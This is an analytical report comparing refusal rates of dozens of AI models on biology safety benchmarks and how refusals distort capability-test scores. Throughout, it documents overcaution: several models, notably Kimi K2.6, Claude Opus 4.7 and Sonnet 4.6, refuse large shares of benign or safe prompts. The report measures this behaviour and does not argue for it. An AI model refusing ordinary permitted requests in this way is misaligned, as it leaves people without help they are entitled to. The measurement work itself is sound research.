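Two research teams each tested a large set of models on identical biology prompts. In both studies, some models refused almost nothing and others refused more than 90% of the prompts. Neither team checked whether the answers were correct, so the results show which models refuse most but not how much refusals would lower their scores on a knowledge test. Several of the same models have also been run on capability tests, and their refusal rates there were often very different.

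### Nineteen models on the same protein-design prompts

In their May 2026 tests for RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues recorded refusal rates from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They also ran 15 separate prompts that openly ask for help making something more harmful. The table shows ten of the models.

| Model | All 141 prompts | Benign | Dual-use | 15 openly harmful prompts |
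|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2.7% | 0.4% | 6.8% | 89.3% |
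| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Eleven of the 19 models refused fewer than 10% of the main prompts. Three models refused more than half of even the benign prompts, while thirteen refused 6% or fewer of them.

A model's region of origin had no detectable effect on how often it refused benign prompts. The median refusal rate was 4.3% for US models and 1.5% for Asian ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.39). The test could have detected only a large effect, because it compared about ten US models with six Asian ones and rates varied widely within both groups. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, had the highest rate of all, while two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused less than 1% of prompts. The only European model was Mistral Large 3.

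### Why Anthropic's models refused more

Refusal rates varied widely by the company providing the model. Anthropic's four models refused 43.8% of benign prompts, 93.1% of borderline ones and every dual-use one. Other companies' models refused an average of 12.9% of benign prompts, 16.5% of borderline ones and 25.2% of dual-use ones.

Weidener and colleagues summarise this difference as an odds ratio of 21, after allowing for the type of task and the risk level of the target. The odds of refusal are the number of refusals divided by the number of answers. If other companies' models refuse a prompt 20% of the time, their odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 21 gives 21 to 4, which is a refusal rate of 84%.

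The 95% interval for that figure is 14.6 to 30.3 if prompts are treated as the independent observations, but 5.7 to 77.6 if models are. The wider interval would put the refusal rate in the example anywhere from 59% to 95%. It is the better guide to how another model might behave, because the analysis used more than 12,000 responses but only 18 models, four of them from Anthropic.

A single odds ratio also doesn't show how much the gap varied with risk. The ratio calculated directly from the average rates is about 5 for benign prompts and 68 for borderline ones. It has no finite value for dual-use prompts because Anthropic's models answered none of them.

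Weidener and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's access path, which includes the model and any filters that check the request or the reply, rather than to the model weights alone. The most direct evidence is that every refusal from an Anthropic model on the 15 openly harmful prompts was a filter block. Filter blocks also caused most refusals by the two Anthropic models in the team's system-prompt test.

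They also point out that 2,218 of Anthropic's 2,223 refusals on the main prompts had safety policy as their recorded reason. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring rules automatically assigned that reason to filter blocks, and it was also the most common reason recorded for other companies' refusals.

The close agreement between two Claude versions is more persuasive. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each answered the same prompts several times, and their results differed in only 6 of 703 matched attempts. If the refusals came from the models themselves, two separately trained models would probably have disagreed more often, whereas one filter checking identical requests would give nearly identical results. If the models did share a filter, their results were also less independent than the statistical analysis assumes, and even the wider interval may be too narrow.

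Similar refusals occur outside biology. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests whether models can simulate environments, such as games, in text. Of the 20 models tested, four Claude models produced all 3,696 provider-level refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 items about code (71%) but 11 of 334 about games (3%).

Refusal rates also differed between providers in an earlier chemistry study by David Noever and Forrest McKee. According to Weidener and colleagues, the pair asked four models questions about controlled substances in 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions, while a Mistral model attempted all of them.

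Refusals caused by a filter are little help in interpreting a capability test run without one, so Opus 4.7's high refusal rate on RefusalBench can't be used to correct a score that Anthropic obtained with its filters off. Running RefusalBench with and without the filters would show how many of the refusals come from the models themselves.

### Fifty-two models on BioTIER

BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, covers more models and more dangerous requests. According to Marshall and colleagues, 15 specialists wrote its 542 prompts. Models are supposed to refuse 398 and answer the other 144.

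Of the 398 high-risk prompts, 249 cover subjects that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as obtaining live pathogens or evading DNA screening. The other 149 concern research with both beneficial and harmful uses, which SecureBio would open to verified scientists but not to the public. The 144 safe prompts cover ordinary biology and harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as vaccines, epidemiology and the history of weapons treaties.

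SecureBio ran each BioTIER prompt ten times on 52 models between April and June 2026. A filter block counted as a refusal, and three judge models voted on the other replies. The judges counted a reply as a refusal if it gave only general information in place of what the user had asked for, so BioTIER's rates include soft refusals.

DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the high-risk prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. Most models answered over 98% of the safe prompts. The main exceptions were Sonnet 4.6, which answered 76.3%, and Opus 4.7, which answered 78.7%. About 70% of the safe prompts these two usually refused were on sensitive subjects, compared with 42% of all safe prompts.

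**Closed and open-weight models** differed most at the highest refusal rates. Eight Claude models refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts, while the highest rate for an open-weight model was 47.1%, from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But many older closed models were just as permissive as open ones. The Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9–12%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 series about 11–26%. Filters probably account for some of the gap at the top, since open-weight models can run without them.

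Reflection later ran BioTIER on its own Beam model and 12 other open-weight models. Three of them refused more than half of the high-risk prompts.

| Open-weight model | High-risk prompts refused in Reflection's test |
|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 77.1% |
| Beam | 64.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% |
| The other ten | 35.9% or fewer |

Muse Glimmer's refusal rate is higher than those SecureBio recorded for most closed models, so open weights don't rule out frequent refusals. But the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. Reflection's rate for gpt-oss-120b is 14 points higher than SecureBio's, even though both used the same prompts and the model's highest reasoning setting.

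The two teams used different judge models, and one of Reflection's three judges was gpt-oss-120b itself. Stricter judges can't fully explain the gap, because Reflection's rate for another model, GLM-5.2, was at most 2.5 points higher than SecureBio's. The teams also treated empty replies differently. Reflection counted them as refusals, while SecureBio judged the model's reasoning instead whenever the team could recover it. If gpt-oss-120b often reasoned about a prompt and then returned nothing, Reflection would have counted more refusals.

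Kimi K2.6's results on RefusalBench and BioTIER differ much more. It refused 91.5% of RefusalBench's benign prompts, but on BioTIER it refused fewer than 30% of the high-risk prompts and answered about 98% or more of the safe ones. Reflection also found that it refused at most 35.9% of the high-risk prompts. Kimi's weights are therefore unlikely to explain its RefusalBench result. Weidener and colleagues reached the model through a third-party service, so a filter or fault in that service is one possible cause. Without Kimi, RefusalBench's refusal rates would still range from 0.1% to 90.9%, and the gap between Anthropic and the other companies would be wider.

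Marshall and colleagues found that cautious models usually refused nearly everything that more permissive models refused, and more. This limits the usefulness of comparing capability scores on only the questions that every model answered. If refusals on a knowledge test follow the same pattern, the most cautious model will largely determine which questions remain.

### How refusals changed between versions

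BioTIER allows comparisons between versions because SecureBio used the same prompts and scoring throughout. Refusals of high-risk prompts rose sharply from one generation to the next in several families, but have changed much less within recent generations.

| Family | Earlier models | Later models, in order of version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 series: about 11–26% | GPT-5: 73.4%; GPT-5.4: 73.3%; GPT-5.5: 67.2%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 66% |
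| Google | Gemini 2.5 series: about 9–12% | Gemini 3 Flash: 54.3%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | Sonnet 4: 28.1% | Sonnet 4.5: just over 90%; Sonnet 4.6: 96.4% |
| Claude Opus | Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5: just over 90% | Opus 4.6: 94.1%; Opus 4.7: 95.5%; Opus 4.8: 94.9% |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio's later report on that model. The refusal rate for OpenAI's models rose with GPT-5 and has since varied without a clear upward trend. Opus's rate has stayed above 90% throughout, so it has had little room to rise.

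RefusalBench gives a different result for Opus because its benign prompts leave room for refusals to rise. Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of them, Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Opus 4.7 refused a majority of attempts on 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had mostly answered, and the reverse happened on none. Of those 23 prompts, 21 were benign. All three versions refused every dual-use prompt.

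A change like that could make a new model look less knowledgeable. Suppose the old and new versions refused a test's questions as often as they refused RefusalBench's benign prompts, and both would have answered 60% of the refused questions correctly. The 43-point rise in the refusal rate would then lower the raw score by 26 points, even if the new version knew just as much. Weidener and colleagues tested all three versions in the same month, so a general change to Anthropic's filters over time can't explain the rise. Anthropic may have put a stricter filter in front of Opus 4.7, or trained the model differently.

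A model's refusals can also change while its name stays the same. In July 2026, Marshall and colleagues reran BioTIER on four models they first tested in May.

| Model | High-risk prompts refused in May | In July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | No real change |

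GPT-5.5 changed more in two months than the full-size GPT-5 models in the earlier table differ from one another. A small difference between two versions may therefore come from testing them on different dates. The share of safe prompts each model answered changed by at most about two points, so Google's new filter, which accounted for nearly all of Gemini's refusals in July, had little effect on harmless questions. Its effect, if any, on knowledge test scores is unknown.

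Refusal rates on capability tests show no consistent trend across OpenAI's models either. On WCB, the rate fell from about 16% for GPT-5.4 to 4.9% for the pre-release version of GPT-5.5, though different filters may explain some of the drop. On OpenAI's Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting test, the estimated rate rose from 19% for GPT-5.4 to 27% for GPT-6 Astra.

Refusal rates can differ as much between models of the same generation as between successive versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts, less than half the rate of the larger Claude models of its generation. Marshall and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic concentrating its strongest protections on its most capable models. That policy could distort comparisons of raw scores within a family, because the most knowledgeable models would also lose the most points to refusals.

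### Whether refusing dangerous requests predicts lost points

RefusalBench offers the best-controlled comparison because the same team ran the openly harmful and benign prompts, using the same system prompt and written answers for both sets. Seven models refused all 15 openly harmful prompts, but their refusal rates on benign prompts ranged from 3.0% for Grok 4.20 to 91.5% for Kimi K2.6.

Those differences would greatly affect scores on a knowledge test. If each model refused the test's questions as often as it refused the benign prompts, and would have answered 60% of the refused questions correctly, refusals would lower Grok 4.20's score by about 2 points and Opus 4.7's by about 46. Refusal rates on the openly harmful prompts don't show this difference, because both models refused all of them.

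A low refusal rate on openly harmful prompts is more informative than a high one, because a model that answers such prompts is unlikely to refuse milder ones. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused hardly any of the openly harmful prompts and less than 1% of the main set.

GPT-5.4 Mini looks like an exception, since it refused 10.7% of the openly harmful prompts but 42.1% of the dual-use ones. The counting method may explain this. Weidener and colleagues detected refusals of the openly harmful prompts by phrase matching, which misses soft refusals. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5.4 Mini gave more soft refusals than any other model.

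Using a refusal benchmark to predict how much refusals lower a model's score on another benchmark can give a large error. gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts in Reflection's test, but only 0.6% of WMDP's biology questions in Meta's. Applying the BioTIER rate to the model's refusal-corrected WMDP score of 86.8% would predict a loss of 53 points (61.3% × 86.8%), but the estimated loss was half a point.

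Much of that difference probably comes from the content of the prompts. BioTIER's high-risk prompts ask for help with things a model should not do, while WMDP excludes questions considered sensitive. Content can matter a lot even when the format stays the same. In Reflection's results, Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts but only 4.9% of WCB, although both tests require written answers. Some of that gap exists because Reflection counted only explicit refusals on WCB.

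Question format also affects refusal rates. In the experiment by Epifantsev and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B refused 10.1% of WMDP's questions in open-ended form but almost none in multiple choice. If the format affected gpt-oss-120b as much as Llama, it would explain about ten points of gpt-oss-120b's 61-point gap. The effect could be larger, because gpt-oss-120b had different safety training and nobody has published its refusal rate on the open-ended questions.

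The definition of refusal also adds to the gap, because BioTIER's rates include soft refusals, which a single-letter answer can't express. Meta and Reflection also ran the model separately, with different prompts and procedures, so the two rates don't come from a controlled experiment. If the model refused WMDP questions at SecureBio's lower BioTIER rate of 47.1%, it would still lose 41 points, about 80 times the estimate.

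Other models have taken both BioTIER and capability tests. On a first look, those that refuse dangerous requests more often also seem to refuse more capability-test questions.

| Model | High-risk BioTIER prompts refused | Refusals on capability tests | Filters during capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Just over 90% | Over 50% of MBCT, over 90% of HPCT | Not stated |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 35% of HPCT, about 16% of WCB | Not stated |
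| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% in May | None on VCT or MBCT, 0.1% of HPCT, 4.9% of WCB | Off |
| Beam | 64.6% | 4.9% of WCB | None (open weights) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.1% or 61.3% | 0.6% of WMDP biology, none on HPCT | None (open weights) |

Filters alone could produce this pattern. The three models that refused fewer than 5% of test questions had no filter during the capability tests, while the two that refused more may have had one. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are only six points apart on BioTIER, but refusals lowered GPT-5.4's HPCT score far more than GPT-5.5's.

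GPT-5.5 also refused 57.9% of RefusalBench's benign prompts through the public service, but none of MBCT's questions on routine laboratory methods. A filter is the likely cause, since one caused most of GPT-5.5's refusals of routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal, though the benchmarks' different subjects and formats may explain some of the difference. GPT-6 Astra's refusals on Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting suggest that a model can also refuse without a filter.

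Models may also differ in the kinds of question they refuse. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Two models with the same BioTIER refusal rate could therefore lose different numbers of points on a test of facts. This might partly explain why Opus 4 refused so many questions in its capability tests, although HPCT and MBCT mostly ask about practical laboratory work.

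In Reflection's tests, Beam refused 62.9% of prompts in a broad BioTIER category that includes high-risk prompts about evading DNA screening, but it refused in none of its completed attempts at ABC-Bench's Screening Evasion task. It scored 27.9% on average on that task, and refusals can't explain any of the shortfall. Reflection found that Beam often chose methods that the marking scheme didn't recognise, or carried out a recognised method badly.

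Similarly, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused many of BioTIER's high-risk prompts but never refused to judge a protein sequence in Ali and colleagues' study, even when the sequence stood in for a toxin. This may be because a sequence of letters contains none of the words that make a written request look dangerous.

A developer may also be able to make a model refuse more dangerous requests without lowering its scores. LatchBio retested Grok 4.6 after xAI updated the version it was serving. The new version was the best LatchBio had tested at refusing tasks with a disguised hazard while completing routine ones. Nearly all of its refusals came from the model rather than a filter. LatchBio found no mistaken refusals on its other biology benchmarks, where Grok's results were comparable to those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

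LatchBio's summary reports only that Grok refused more than half of the hazardous tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones, so Grok could still have refused a substantial share of the routine tasks. In LatchBio's separate BioSecBench-Function results, refusals could have lowered Grok 4.6's score by at most about one point in xAI's own harness.
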